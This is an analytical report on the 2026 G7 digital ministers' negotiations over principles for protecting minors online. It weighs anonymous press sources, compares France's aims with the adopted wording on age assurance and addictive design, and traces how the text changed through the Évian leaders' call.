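| Who spoke | What they told Politico | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Four anonymous people familiar with the talks | The talks ran on because governments had trouble agreeing on the wording | Officials met again on 26 and 27 May |
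| One anonymous French official | The United States and the United Kingdom were trying to "water down" the commitments on children | Partial for the United States, from other French officials; none for the United Kingdom |
| Three industry representatives | Child safety had become a sore point | The French official's complaint |
| One of those three | French "rigidity" was complicating the talks | None |
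| A spokesperson for the French digital ministry | There were no tensions, only discussions that would go on until the end | French optimism in public about the text on minors |
| A White House official | Technology companies should protect children and give parents more control | Published American policy |
| The British technology department | Declined to comment | Not applicable |

The four people who described the prolonged talks may well be the one French official and three industry representatives, since the numbers match. If so, only one of them worked for a government taking part in the talks, and nobody from the American or British side described the negotiation.

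The French official was probably well informed, because France wrote the drafts and its negotiators would have seen every change other governments requested. But the official also had reasons to complain to a journalist that week. The complaint could direct blame at the US and UK if the declaration turned out weak, and it could press them to give ground in the remaining days, since neither wanted to look careless about children. These motives do not make the claim false, but it needs a second source, preferably one outside the French government.

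The complaint about French "rigidity" has the same weakness. Technology companies mostly prefer lighter rules, so someone from the industry would naturally see a government that insisted on firm ones as the obstacle. *techUK joins TECH7 Summit in Paris to launch joint statement* (Breare, 2026) describes a group of digital trade associations from the G7 countries and the EU that aims to give the sector a say in G7 discussions. Its members met government representatives and technology companies in Paris on 28 May. People in these circles can hear a good deal about a negotiation without taking part in it, though nothing identifies Politico's three sources as members of the group.

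The two accusations may describe the same quarrel. When a government refuses to change a sentence, the others can find it rigid while it thinks they are weakening the text. Neither source identifies the sentence in any of the summaries. The argument could have been about age checks, addictive features, the duties of companies or something more technical.

The French spokesperson tried to calm things down, saying that France would publish a document and that, because it held the presidency until December, it could go further later if it did not get far enough now. In saying this, the spokesperson also conceded that France might not get everything it wanted by Friday. "A document" is vaguer than a declaration by all seven members and could have meant a text in France's name alone. That may be reading too much into a translated remark, although France did publish one of the energy papers in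 its own name.

The White House official restated the administration's policy on companies and parents. In the summaries, at least, the official neither confirmed nor denied that American negotiators had asked for weaker wording. The British refusal to comment is no more informative, because government departments often decline to discuss ongoing talks.

### Where the summaries differ

The most important difference is whether the United States and the United Kingdom coordinated. In Gândul's version, they had apparently agreed to try to dilute the commitments, which suggests that they did. In DCNews' version, both were trying to dilute them, but perhaps separately and for different reasons. LB.ua went further than either and wrote that the two countries opposed the French plan for a common protection framework and wanted to soften the text considerably. Without the English original, it is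 safer to make only the weaker claim that a French official thought both countries wanted softer wording.

They also differ over the cause of the delay. According to Gândul, the four anonymous people blamed difficulties over the wording of "the document", meaning the whole declaration on technology policy. In its summary, they do not specifically blame the passage on children, though a reader could easily infer that because the article was about child safety.

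LB.ua cited both the disagreements and "France's position" as causes. The second probably comes from the industry representative who complained of rigidity. But LB.ua left out all three industry representatives, so it presented one anonymous person's opinion as fact. It also omitted the French spokesperson's denial.

DCNews wrote that negotiations were being "accelerated", while Gândul wrote that they had been prolonged. Both could be true if officials had missed a deadline and were hurrying to finish. DCNews also reported that diplomats expected the talks to continue until the last moment, but the French spokesperson had used almost the same words, so this may not come from an additional source.

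### The negotiating calendar

The press kit of the Direction générale des Entreprises for 29 May includes a list of the year's meetings:

- 24–25 February: first working meeting, held remotely
- 24–25 March: second working meeting, in Paris
- 15 April: online session
- 22–23 April: third working meeting, in Paris
- 12–13 May: online session
- 20 May: online session
- 26–27 May: fourth working meeting, in Paris
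- 29 May: ministers' meeting

According to Gândul, Politico's sources said that the talks had passed an initial deadline the week before and resumed on Tuesday and Wednesday. Those days were 26 and 27 May, the dates of the fourth working meeting. So officials either called the fourth meeting to extend the talks, or had planned it long before and used it to finish the overdue text.

The dates suggest that the fourth meeting was planned. The first three meetings were about four weeks apart, and the fourth came just under five weeks after the third. Each lasted two days. The ministry numbered the fourth in the same series and listed the online sessions separately. Without the fourth meeting, more than a month would have passed between the officials' last full meeting and the ministers' meeting, a long gap for a text with unresolved points.

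However, French officials drew up this list after the event and could have given a hastily added meeting the next number. Adding one would not have been very difficult either, since delegations already had to be in Paris for the industry events on 28 May and the ministers' meeting on 29 May, and would have needed to arrive only a few days early.

The French Economy Ministry's *Présidence française du G7 filières finances et numérique* (2026), the press kit of 3 February, lists only the ministers' meeting for the digital track. It omits the working meeting of 24 February, which was three weeks away and which officials had surely arranged by then, so its omission of the May meeting doesn't show that the May meeting was still unplanned. An early copy of the ministry's web page on the method, calendar and results of the digital track could settle the matter if it gave the dates.

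The two accounts are easy to reconcile. Officials may have hoped to agree on the text by the online session on Wednesday 20 May and keep the fourth meeting for the annexes and final checks, then carried the open points over when they missed that target. Monday 25 May was a public holiday in France, Britain and the United States, so Tuesday 26 May was the first practical day to resume. In that case the sources were right that the negotiation overran, even though nobody had to call an extra meeting. This is an inference, but it fits all the dates.

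Officials spent one day in online sessions between the second and third meetings and three days between the third and fourth, which suggests that there was a lot left to do. That would be normal for any joint text nearing its deadline, and it doesn't indicate which subject took up the time.

### The quarrel over AI's energy use

France was optimistic about reaching agreement on child protection, AI security and the use of AI by small companies, but saw little chance of common ground on the environment, according to The Star's *Online child protection likely to find favour at digital G7* (2026). "The environment may be where it's going to be most complicated," Le Hénanff told AFP on the day of Politico's report, according to the same article.

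This evidence is stronger than the evidence for a deadlock over children, because a minister gave it on the record. It is still a French account, and French officials had a reason to sound confident about the negotiations on child safety, which matters to Macron. But if the French government had expected the issue to prevent a declaration, it would probably not have told a news agency two days earlier that it expected a consensus.

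France had asked for a lot on the environment. In February it wanted the G7 to work on the energy, water and metals that digital technology consumes, and on supplying data centres with low-carbon power. By May it had added electronic waste, pollution and common methods for measuring environmental impact. The Americans objected even to the title of the environmental chapter. That dispute may have left a trace in the press kit for 29 May. The timetable has ministers discussing the "sustainability" of the digital sector, but the chapter title refers to its "performance". The mismatch could be the result of careless editing or of a late change to the heading.

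On the morning of the meeting, Le Hénanff was still predicting intentions more than firm commitments on this subject. According to AFP, France saw a risk that some members would not sign the document on sustainable technology.

The form of the published papers supports her. The principles on minors, which the G7 ministers adopted, open with "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers". The annex on energy and resources, *Illustrative list of G7 governmental and private actors' existing practices* (2026), carries only the French presidency's name. It lists things that governments and companies already do, such as making data centres use less water and energy, and contains no new commitments. The main declaration also has a passage on resource use.

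After the meeting, CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026), an AFP story, described energy as a key sticking point with the United States and child protection as common ground. Le Hénanff admitted that it would have been "highly ambitious" to expect very precise and robust action from Washington. But the headline applies "limited" to both subjects, and the French version, Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026), called the whole result an *accord a minima*, a bare-minimum agreement. Both versions suggest that France did not get everything it wanted on minors either.

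The ministers adopted one declaration covering all four priorities, with an annex on each, so an unresolved dispute over data centres' energy use kept the whole package open and could delay the text on children. Negotiators could also have traded one subject against another. For example, France might have accepted softer language on age checks in return for a sentence on electricity consumption. This is a guess, as no source reports such a trade.

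### American objections and French firmness

American resistance to new rules for companies is the best-supported explanation for the dispute over minors, although the evidence comes almost entirely from French officials. They told reporters on 27 May that the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players", Herrero reported. Their complaint did not single out child safety. But one of France's three published aims for the principles was to commit digital companies to protective measures, and a delegation that would not discuss regulating companies was bound to object to firm wording on those measures.

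POLITICO Pro's *The G-7 Tech Summit* (2026) describes the American approach as "innovation-first" and at odds with some allies' regulatory priorities. It lists children's online safety among the subjects that shaped the negotiations. The page is an advertisement for a subscriber analysis and names no new source.

A commitment by companies to change addictive features would have conflicted with the White House's published preference for parental control, which makes an American objection plausible but does not prove it. The United States may also have considered that it takes over the G7 presidency from France in 2027, and that other members could then have pressed it to follow up whatever it had signed in Paris. This is a weak motive, because the country holding the presidency can leave a subject off its programme. The handover does limit the French spokesperson's promise of further progress,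 since France could rely on the presidency only until the end of December.

ABC Color's *Francia anticipa avances en el G7 en la protección de los menores* (2026) noted that the United States sent Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rather than a minister. His rank is weak evidence of Washington's level of interest in the subject, because a presidential adviser may have more influence over policy than many ministers do, and Japan's delegation included two vice-ministers alongside its minister of state.

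French inflexibility is harder to judge, but the two French press kits offer some evidence. The kit of 3 February listed protective settings for minors and "age-control mechanisms or the promotion" of easy parental controls, and it did not rule out self-declaration of age. In the kit of 29 May, the principles were to include age checks that excluded self-declaration. The published French demand thus became stricter during the talks, which gives some support to the complaint about rigidity. However, it may only have become more precise, as demands usually do once officials start drafting.

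France scaled back its plans for follow-up. In February it wanted an action plan to turn the principles into practical cooperation between G7 countries, and it was considering a scientific platform to assess the risks that minors face online. The May kit contains neither, only a general aim of closer scientific cooperation. France may have met objections, run out of time or found the platform too expensive. Whatever the reason, its willingness to publish its aims without the action plan it had announced shows that it was flexible on some points. According to ABC Color, the presidency also insisted that it did not want sticking points to paralyse it and would look for progress where members agreed.

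Le Hénanff said that morning that France had taken a strong stand on children and that the G7 was now aware of the need to protect them from risks she called systemic, which she blamed on the platforms and their models. Her remarks show how France could be both firm and flexible. It could count the other countries' recognition of the risks as progress, since this was easier to get than their acceptance of a duty, and still ask them to accept one.

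Much of the delay was normal, since G7 texts are often unfinished until the last hours. Lescure, the economy minister, said on the Friday morning that members agreed on some things and agreed less on others, "as always in the G7". His German colleague, Karsten Wildberger, called the preliminary discussions very good. Ministers make such remarks on arrival however the talks are going, but these ministers did adopt the declaration on the planned day.

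Ordinary bargaining explains why officials were still negotiating in the last week. A minister and several French officials cited disagreements over energy, and one French official and three people from the industry cited child safety. Energy was probably the bigger obstacle, but nobody outside the talks can tell how many of the extra hours went to either subject.

### Why the United Kingdom might have objected

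The only evidence that Britain wanted weaker wording is one French official's remark to Politico, whereas the accusation against the United States fits a wider set of French complaints. When French officials complained to reporters on 27 May about regulating companies, they complained about the United States. After the meeting, Le Hénanff talked about American reservations on energy, and neither AFP nor Agence Europe reported any criticism of Britain.

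The British government's announcement after the meeting gives little indication of whether it had resisted the French commitments. It presented the result as the strongest collective commitments the G7 had ever made on the subject, and welcomed the expectation that companies would build in safety from the start, "underpinned by effective age assurance". A government would write this whether it had fought for strong wording or had softened the text and was happy with the outcome. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, did not mention any disagreement.

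If the French official was right, Britain's reasons must be inferred, because no British official has given any. The most convincing explanation is that the government had not yet responded to the consultation on children's use of social media. English courts expect ministers to keep an open mind until they have considered the replies to a consultation. If a minister had just signed an international promise to restrict features such as infinite scrolling, companies could have argued that the decision was already made. This would explain why a country with strict rules of its own wanted cautious language for a few weeks. It would also mean that Britain objected mostly to wording on addictive design or a minimum age, and much less to age checks for harmful content.

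Britain may also have wanted to protect its own legal model, which required strong age checks only for the most harmful content. The French aim of excluding self-declaration was broader. British negotiators could have asked for a text that described how well a check should work, without ruling out a method for every service. A French official might well have seen this as weakening the text, though the British would have called it more accurate. Britain had left the EU, so it also had some reason to want a G7 text that did more than repeat the EU's guidance. All of this is plausible, but there is no British amendment to check it against.

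Relations with Washington are the most obvious explanation for Britain's position, but there is little evidence that the two governments coordinated. Both had refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in 2025. Siding with the United States on a non-binding text would have done Britain little harm, since its own law would remain in force whatever the G7 wrote, and might have avoided another argument with an administration that already disliked the Online Safety Act. Only Gândul reports that the two had agreed to try to dilute the commitments, and that may be a loose translation. Britain had also kept its law despite American complaints, so it was evidently willing to disagree with Washington about children's safety when it considered the issue important enough.

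It is also possible that the British asked for much less than the Americans did. A French negotiator could have named both countries together even if the Americans wanted to change a whole passage and the British only a few words in it.

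## The wording adopted on 29 May, compared with what France had sought

No leaked draft of the declaration is public. Gândul and DCNews' *SUA și Marea Britanie intră în conflict cu Franța* summarised Politico's report without quoting any disputed sentences, so nobody outside the talks can tell which lines the Americans and the British wanted to change. The best alternative is to compare the aims France published with the wording the ministers adopted.

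That comparison probably understates what France gave up, because the press kit, the French G7 Presidency's *Présidence française du G7* (2026), dates from the day of the meeting. But press kits are usually blunter than negotiated texts, so France's own first draft may well have contained some of the cautious phrases that now look like concessions.

The ministers adopted two texts that deal with minors, a declaration and a three-page annex of principles. The G7 (2026) declaration has five paragraphs on the subject, largely identical to the opening of the principles. The principles cover age assurance, safety by design, sexual abuse material, parental controls, education, risk management and cooperation with researchers and other outsiders.

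### French aims and adopted wording

| Subject | What France wanted | What the ministers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A "common protection framework", in the phrase Politico reported | A "Common Set of Principles" |
| Age checks | Checks that exclude self-declaration | "Robust, reliable, risk-based" age assurance, with no mention of self-declaration |
| Product design | Recognition of addictive features as a risk | Concerns about "attention and engagement maximizing features" |
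| Commitments | States and companies to take the necessary measures | Ministers "support" the principles and "call on" providers to act on them |
| Parental controls | Easy to use | Easy to use, effective, respectful of privacy, and interoperable "when technically feasible" |
| Research | A scientific platform to assess risks, considered in February | French presidency to "initiate discussions" on a scientific initiative |

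France had already been planning a set of principles in February, so the change from "framework" to "set of principles" is weak evidence that the text was diluted. In the adopted text, "protection frameworks" belong to companies, and in Principle 6 the G7 asks digital services to adapt theirs.

A framework in the stronger sense would have needed a timetable or someone to check on progress, and the ministers provided neither. UNICEF seems to have expected more, since it asked governments and industry to publish "the agreed implementation plan" with clear timelines. Neither adopted text contains such a plan. UNICEF may have known of an unpublished one or been referring loosely to the closing paragraph of the principles, in which ministers promise to cooperate.

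The proposed scientific platform was cut back the most. The May press kit no longer mentioned it, but part of the idea survived in the declaration, where the French presidency undertakes to start discussions on "a scientific initiative". Only France makes this promise, so the other members did not have to agree to fund anything or take part.

### Age checks

France's clearest loss was on self-declaration, which the ministers did not mention. They wrote that "effective age assurance is key" and listed seven qualities the methods should have. A robust method is hard to fool, and a reliable one usually gives the right answer. "Risk-based" means a dangerous service needs a stricter check than a harmless one. "Interoperable" suggests that a proof of age obtained for one service should work on another.

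The omission is more puzzling because the French press kit lists the exclusion of self-declaration among the things that "the Principles negotiated with the members of the G7" aim to set out, not merely as something France wanted. French officials may have written this before the last working meeting, when the draft still excluded self-declaration. If so, another government had the phrase removed in the final days, and the press kit is the closest any published paper comes to showing that the text was diluted. But the officials may also have thought that "robust" and "reliable" ruled out self-declaration anyway, and described the text as they understood it.

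The adopted wording sets out how well a check should work but does not rule out any method. British law takes much the same approach. The wording would also have suited the American administration, which was prepared to accept a parent's word. It is therefore consistent with a request from either government, but does not show that either made one.

France did better on the range of services covered. Principle 1 covers pornography, alcohol and tobacco, which are illegal for minors, and also "digital services that pose risks for minors". That could easily include a social network on which strangers can message children. This wording is therefore broader than the British duty to use strong checks, but much less strict.

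The United States also moved some way from its earlier position. In its 2024 joint statement with Britain, it mentioned age assurance only when describing British law. In Paris it supported a text that calls effective age assurance "key", even though its administration was more hostile to foreign platform rules than Biden's had been.

### Features that hold children's attention

The word "addictive" does not appear in the English text of either document. In the press kit, French officials had called the features themselves *addictogènes*, meaning likely to cause addiction. In the principles, the ministers say that the features maximise attention and engagement, and that "these can lead to" compulsive or habit-forming use.

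The difference is probably substantive. Addiction has a medical meaning, and a company defending its product in court would not want its own government to have called the product addictive. "Habit-forming" is milder, and "can" leaves the company free to argue that its service has no such effect.

The ministers are also cautious about the danger, noting that others, including scientists, have raised concerns. A word is missing from the English sentence before "threaten their physical and mental health", so it is unclear whether the ministers themselves assert the threat. In the French version, a translation dated 17 June (G7, 2026), the translators chose the stronger reading and wrote that the features threaten minors' health. They also restored the French vocabulary, using *addictogènes* for "habit-forming" in one place and *addictive* in another.

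France kept more of what it wanted in Principle 2, which deals with safety by design. The principle includes default settings to protect minors' privacy, stop others from locating or contacting them without consent, and shield them from features that lead to compulsive use. The ministers also wrote that recommendation systems "should not maximize minors' attention and engagement online". This is the firmest sentence on product design in the document, and it goes beyond the White House's March policy framework, which did not address recommendation algorithms.

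The rest of the sentence is less strict. Recommendation systems should "rather give parents and minors setting tools" so that they have more control. A video app could plausibly argue that it had given families control by adding a switch that turns off personalised recommendations, even if it left them on by default. The first half of the sentence counts against this reading, because the app would still be maximising the attention of every child who never found the switch.

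The ministers also listed parental controls as an example of safety by design, although such controls help only if a parent uses them. This let France keep its concept and the United States see its preferred tools listed under it, though it is unknown whether anyone planned it that way.

### What governments and companies promised

France wanted the principles to *engager* states and companies to take "the necessary measures". In the closing paragraph of the G7 principles, the ministers instead commit themselves to more cooperation between governments, "with a view to applying the necessary, rights-respecting measures". The measures are the intended result of that cooperation, so a government that attends the meetings but changes no rules at home has arguably met its commitment.

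Companies made no commitments because they were not parties to the text. The ministers "call on" them to put the principles into action and to work out practical methods with others. The declaration's wording is even weaker. The ministers only "note the importance" of action by companies and governments, and "note" is about the mildest verb diplomats use for something they do not oppose. Elsewhere in the declaration, they "commend" a reporting system for AI companies and "welcome" several other projects.

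The principles use the word "must" only once, in the passage on child sexual abuse material and criminal activity involving intimate images shared without consent. The ministers note that all G7 countries already outlaw child sexual abuse material, so they used their strongest wording on the subject where they had the least left to settle. Nearly everything else is something companies or governments "should" do.

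Some of these recommendations mostly describe what large companies already do. Digital services should "maintain responsive efforts" to assess risks and "continue innovating" to protect minors, which implies that they already do both. Providers should also "promote" accessible tools for managing screen time, which a company could do by advertising an existing feature. The French translation recommends more, that providers make such tools available.

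The principles do not cite the DSA or the Online Safety Act. The only earlier documents they cite are a G7 action plan from 2021 and a set of industry principles from 2020 against child sexual exploitation, both of which the ministers call voluntary.

### What the qualifying clauses permit

In the principles on sexual abuse material and on risk management, the recommended action has to be consistent with "current applicable legal obligations", meaning those that G7 members have now. This lets a government support the text without passing a new law. British law already requires platforms to assess the risks covered by the risk-management principle, but the United States has no comparable federal duty, so the principle is only a recommendation there.

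"Current" is an odd choice when the opening paragraph calls for "future-proof" principles. Read strictly, it ties the text to the laws of May 2026, before France or Britain had settled on a minimum age. Either country could still go further at home, because the principles do not restrict national legislation. The French translation uses *en vigueur* ("in force"), which can more naturally include laws that take effect later.

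"Technically feasible" qualifies both the method of checking age, which should also be fair and as non-invasive as possible, and the interoperability of parental controls. For example, a bedtime limit that a mother sets on her son's phone would ideally also apply inside each of his apps, which requires phone makers and app companies to exchange information. The ministers do not specify who judges feasibility. In practice, the company that would have to build the system will usually make the first judgement.

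The clause on parental consent is the closest to the American position. Under it, age assurance should be applied in ways that allow for parental consent "when needed". This allows a system in which a parent can vouch for a 13-year-old, which Macron had opposed in April. The clause does not directly contradict his call for a flat minimum age, because a country with such a minimum in law could say that consent is not needed there.

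The ministers also gave freedom of expression a prominent place, calling the protection of free expression and privacy "a core part of protecting minors online" and "fundamental to free societies". A government can use this sentence to reject an age check that would deter adults from reading lawful material, and a company can use it to argue against a strict rule. The sentence would be useful to the US administration, since American courts apply the First Amendment to state age-verification laws. But that isn't enough to conclude that the United States inserted it, because European officials also insist on privacy and fundamental rights when they write about age checks, and French officials had no obvious reason to refuse the sentence.

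In the broadest qualification, near the end, the ministers support the principles "while noting that different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to implementing them. Each government can therefore choose its own methods, and others would find it hard to accuse it of doing too little. For example, one country could require identity checks and another only a leaflet for parents, and both could claim to be implementing the same principle.

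However, the line also protects governments that want strict rules. It leaves France free to set a minimum age of 15 and Britain free to ban under-16s, and either could cite it if Washington complained that they had exceeded the G7 agreement. Any of the seven might have proposed it, whether to allow strict rules or to avoid them. The G7 translation omits "unique" and refers only to each jurisdiction's "own" approaches, which makes little practical difference.

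### The example of a birth date

Suppose a social network asks new users only for a birth date. A 12-year-old girl enters a year that makes her 19. She gets an adult's account, where strangers can message her and the feed shows whatever keeps her watching.

By the French aim, the network fails immediately. It relies on self-declaration, which France wanted to exclude, and there is no need to ask how dangerous the network is or whether another method would have been more intrusive. (The press kit doesn't specify which services the exclusion should cover, but a social network is the obvious case, given that French officials complained in the same chapter about eight-year-olds with accounts.)

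Judging the network takes longer under the adopted text. Its case is weak from the start, because a birth date that a child can change in a second is hardly robust or reliable. It could reply that age assurance should be risk-based and that it removes harmful posts quickly, but that defence would suit a small chess forum better than a service with private messages and a personalised feed. It could also argue, correctly, that typing a date is the least invasive method available. But the ministers wanted the least invasive means of complying with legal obligations, so a method that fails to comply does not qualify.

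The outcome then depends on those obligations, and they differ from country to country:

- In the EU, the Commission's guidelines under the DSA reject self-declaration, so the network would have trouble showing that it protects minors properly.
- In Britain, the network would need a highly effective check to keep children away from pornography or content that encourages suicide. If it kept such material off the service altogether, the law in force in May did not forbid the girl to have an account.
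- In the United States, COPPA would not oblige the network to ask for parental consent, because it doesn't know that the girl is under 13. A stricter state law might require more.

All of these governments could say they follow Principle 1. The text gives critics of the network a good argument, but it does not settle the matter as the French wording would have.

The French wording would not have been binding either, but it would have let campaigners, regulators and members of parliament in any G7 country say that their government had already rejected the method. Under the adopted wording, they first have to argue about whether the check is robust enough for the risk.

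The two approaches differ much less for a pornographic site that asks visitors only to confirm that they are over 18, which any government in the negotiations would have found hard to defend. The ministers name pornography as something age assurance should keep minors away from, and French, British and Texan law already require such sites to verify visitors' ages.

### Editing traces and the French translation

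The published English text still contains marks of the negotiation. Principle 6 begins "Minors' safety is ensured safeguarded by" risk management, and Principle 5 refers to the use of data "to personalize or influence shape" minors' experience. Each phrase has two verbs where the sentence needs one. This usually happens when an editor proposes a replacement and nobody deletes the original word, or when a file loses the formatting that marked the deletion.

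The mistakes "ensured safeguarded" and "influence shape" were in the text as it first circulated. Both appear in the copy of the G7 principles that Japan's communications ministry was hosting by 1 June, and in the G7 version in the University of Toronto's archive. The leaders' June text, on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, repeats "ensured safeguarded". By late July, the French government's copy read "is safeguarded" but still had "influence shape".

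The correction suggests that "safeguarded" was meant to replace "ensured", which would make the sentence slightly softer. Ensuring a child's safety means guaranteeing it, while safeguarding it means protecting it as well as one can. A lawyer for any government or company would prefer "safeguarded". But an editor might also have chosen the word for consistency, because the ministers use "safeguard" twice in the opening paragraph. The change would be a small concession in any case, and the document does not identify who made it.

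The French translators kept the other verb, writing that minors' safety is *garantie*, "guaranteed", which is closer to "ensured". The choice was probably deliberate, since they translated "safeguard" in the opening paragraph with words for preserving and protecting, and used *garantir* for "ensure" in Principles 1 and 2. They may simply have worked from the faulty English text and had to pick one of the two verbs. The French government therefore now publishes an English version in which risk management safeguards children and a French one in which it guarantees their safety. The translators rendered "influence shape" as *orienter*, "to steer", which is closer to "shape".

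The French translation also uses *vérification de l'âge* for "age assurance solutions", although age assurance includes mere estimates of age. French readers may therefore think the ministers negotiated a stricter text than they did. Every page is headed *Traduction*, which indicates that the English is the original.

The only stray brackets in the declaration are in a sentence on energy, which refers to the "reliability and resilience] of energy systems" and then to "secure, reliable, durable, and affordable] energy systems". The G7 text on the Japanese ministry's website has the same brackets, so the archivists in Toronto did not introduce them. Someone evidently removed the opening brackets around words that had been in dispute and missed the closing ones.

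These brackets support the ministers' account that energy was a difficult subject until late in the talks. The adjective "durable" may also reflect that disagreement, though this is a guess. It is an unusual word for an energy supply in English, but *durable* is the normal French word for "sustainable", so each side could have read it as it liked.

No brackets remain in the passage on minors. This doesn't show that governments agreed on it early, because a careful editor would have removed them all.

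The introduction to the declaration shows one sign of editing that involves minors. In the sentence listing the priorities, the item on the resilience of the digital sector ends with "(priority 3).", but after the full stop the sentence continues with a comma and the words "as well as fostering a safer and more secure digital space for minors online". An earlier version seems to have ended at priority 3, and somebody later added the clause on minors, which may have been a separate sentence before. Child protection had been a priority since February, so the edit changed the wording rather than adding a new subject.

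All these traces show that negotiators considered other words. They don't show whether an American, a British or a French official proposed them.

### How governments presented the result

In its announcement, the UK government said the countries had agreed that data sharing between platforms, parents and researchers "should be improved". The ministers had made the weaker statement in Principle 7 that enabling data sharing "can improve understanding" of the risks. The government also described a "commitment" to closer cooperation between providers and families, though no provider had committed to anything. The summary was otherwise fair. It put digital literacy and the risks of AI chatbots first, and mentioned Britain's ambition to be the safest place in the world to be online.

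The European Commission, which Henna Virkkunen represented in Paris, also welcomed the principles. Digital Watch's *EU welcomes G7 adoption of online child protection principles* reports that the Commission saw them as a continuation of European policy, and lists the DSA, the EU's strategy for a better internet for children and its AI Act as measures they build on. The principles share features with European policy, such as protective default settings and privacy-friendly age assurance. But the ministers did not adopt the Commission's rejection of self-declaration, and the Trump administration would hardly have supported a text presented as an extension of the DSA.

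No American statement from that day about the outcome has been found. The nearest substitute is Le Hénanff's description of Kratsios, who represented the United States, as "positive and constructive", reported by the Spanish news agency EFE in *El G7 fija como prioridad internacional la seguridad de los menores*, which Swissinfo carried. The absence of a statement could mean that Washington attached little importance to the principles, or was content with them and saw no need to comment. Agence Europe blamed American reservations for the modest text on data centres, but did not say the same about the text on minors.

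Le Hénanff was the most enthusiastic. At the closing press conference, she called it "a real victory" for France to have got its priority into the final declaration and said nobody could have imagined such commitments from the G7 on protecting minors, Swissinfo reported. She described the age checks as respectful of privacy and the parental controls as more accessible. The press accounts do not report her claiming that the G7 had rejected self-declaration.

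Her claim is reasonable if success meant getting the subject into a text that the United States supported. France got all seven countries to endorse effective age assurance, protective defaults and a sentence against recommendation systems that maximise minors' attention. The victory is less complete when measured against the press kit, because the adopted text omits the one French demand that ruled out an existing practice.

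She also said that the declaration would let governments demand much more of platforms, which would have no choice but to change, CP24 reported. In the French version of the story, on Boursorama, platforms would have to change their *modèle*, which suggests the business model that French officials had criticised in the press kit. Her claim goes well beyond the text the ministers adopted, which calls on companies to act but sets no penalty for those that don't. Platforms will therefore have to change their model only where national or European law requires it.

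## From the Paris principles to the Évian summit and national law

Canadian officials did not expect the G7 leaders to go much further than their digital ministers had. On 11 June, four days before the Évian summit, they told reporters that the leaders were unlikely to agree on government regulation of online harms. They blamed differences among "certain members of the G7" over the proper role of regulation (Le Couteur, 2026, *Canada not expecting traditional joint communique after G7 leaders meet in France*).

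Until then, nearly everything known about this disagreement had come from French officials. The Canadians also spoke anonymously, but they had no obvious reason to promote the French account, so their remark helps support the view that regulation divided the group. It doesn't help establish what Britain wanted, because they did not name the members involved.

The officials also warned reporters not to expect a joint communiqué. One cited the 2019 Biarritz summit as a precedent and hinted that Trump was the reason. Since then, hosts had turned to statements on single issues. On 17 June, the last day of the Évian summit, all seven leaders issued one on child safety, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026).

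### What the leaders changed

| Subject | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 17 June |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they call on | Digital services providers | Companies, governments, public authorities and others |
| Age assurance | Seven qualities, including "robust" and "reliable" | "Effective and innovative" methods that preserve privacy |
| Recommendation systems | Should favour suitable content and not maximise minors' attention | Should favour suitable content |
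| Sexual abuse material | Its creation and distribution "must be prevented" | Companies "must implement effective detection and removal measures" |
| Chatbots | Described as a risk | Providers should add default safety settings, parental controls and age assurance |
| Freedom of expression | "A core part of protecting minors online" | Not mentioned |
| Follow-up | Cooperation, with no date | Ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026 |

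The most significant omission concerns recommendation systems. The leaders repeated the G7 Principles' points about suitable content and tools for families, in the same order, but left out the one against maximising minors' attention. This looks deliberate, although their officials may have worked from an earlier draft that did not yet contain it. Nobody has publicly explained the omission, and the leaders did welcome the Principles as a whole, which still include the point.

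The leaders were also less exacting about age checks. They called for "effective" checks but left out "robust" and "reliable", the best words a critic could have used against a social network that only asks for a birth date.

But the leaders also left out some wording that had suited the United States, including the clause on parental consent and everything on freedom of expression, so their text isn't simply a weaker version of the Principles. They wrote instead that companies should protect users' privacy "according to respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That wording is vague enough to suit both governments that want a ban and those that want to do very little.

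The ministers had not specified who must prevent sexual abuse material, but the leaders gave companies the task of detecting and removing it, along with intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. Detection is a bigger demand than removal because a company has to look for the images before anyone complains. The American Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images only after a victim's request, so on this point Trump endorsed more than US law required.

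The passage on chatbots was probably easier for him to accept. The White House had asked Congress in March for safety features in AI services that minors use, and a House committee had approved specific duties for chatbots. The leaders also added a paragraph on violent extremism and terrorism, asking companies to work with the police against the recruitment of young people, for example by drug traffickers. The ministers had mentioned recruitment only in a list of risks.

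In the copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the leaders call on governments to "prioritize" children's health, privacy and safety but do not promise to regulate, as Canadian officials had predicted. La Nación's *El G7 llamó a los líderes de empresas de IA* (2026) likewise reported that the members agreed on minors but still differed over supervising the digital sector, with Europe wanting stricter oversight and the United States more cautious. The leaders had lunch that day with several executives of the companies they were calling on, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google.

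### Signs of hurried drafting

The leaders' officials evidently copied parts of their text from the ministers'. The double verb "ensured safeguarded", which the French government later corrected in its copy of the Principles, appears in both the French president's website version of the leaders' call and the Canadian copy, so the mistake was probably in the text the leaders issued. Officials either missed the error or did not want to reopen the sentence. The Japanese foreign ministry's provisional translation uses both verbs, saying roughly that protection "is ensured".

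Another sentence got worse when the leaders' officials copied it from the G7 declaration. The ministers had written that some harms may disproportionately affect girls and young women, while others may affect boys and young men. The officials left out "others may", so in their version the same harms affect girls disproportionately and also affect boys.

The partner countries Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call. The Japanese translation names only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea. Brazil and India may have joined after the translators received their text, but La Nación listed all five countries on the day of the summit, so any delay was short.

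### UNICEF, the campaigners and the critics

UNICEF welcomed the ministers' agreement on 1 June as "a pivotal moment for children". Its deputy executive director, Kitty van der Heijden, argued that online harm results from companies' choices about design and governance. She said the Principles therefore had to become "concrete obligations" for those companies quickly, because the world had been too slow with social media and had only a narrow window to do better with AI. For this reason, UNICEF asked for an implementation plan with clear timelines. Two weeks later, the leaders set a date for ministers to assess progress but set no deadlines for companies or governments to act.

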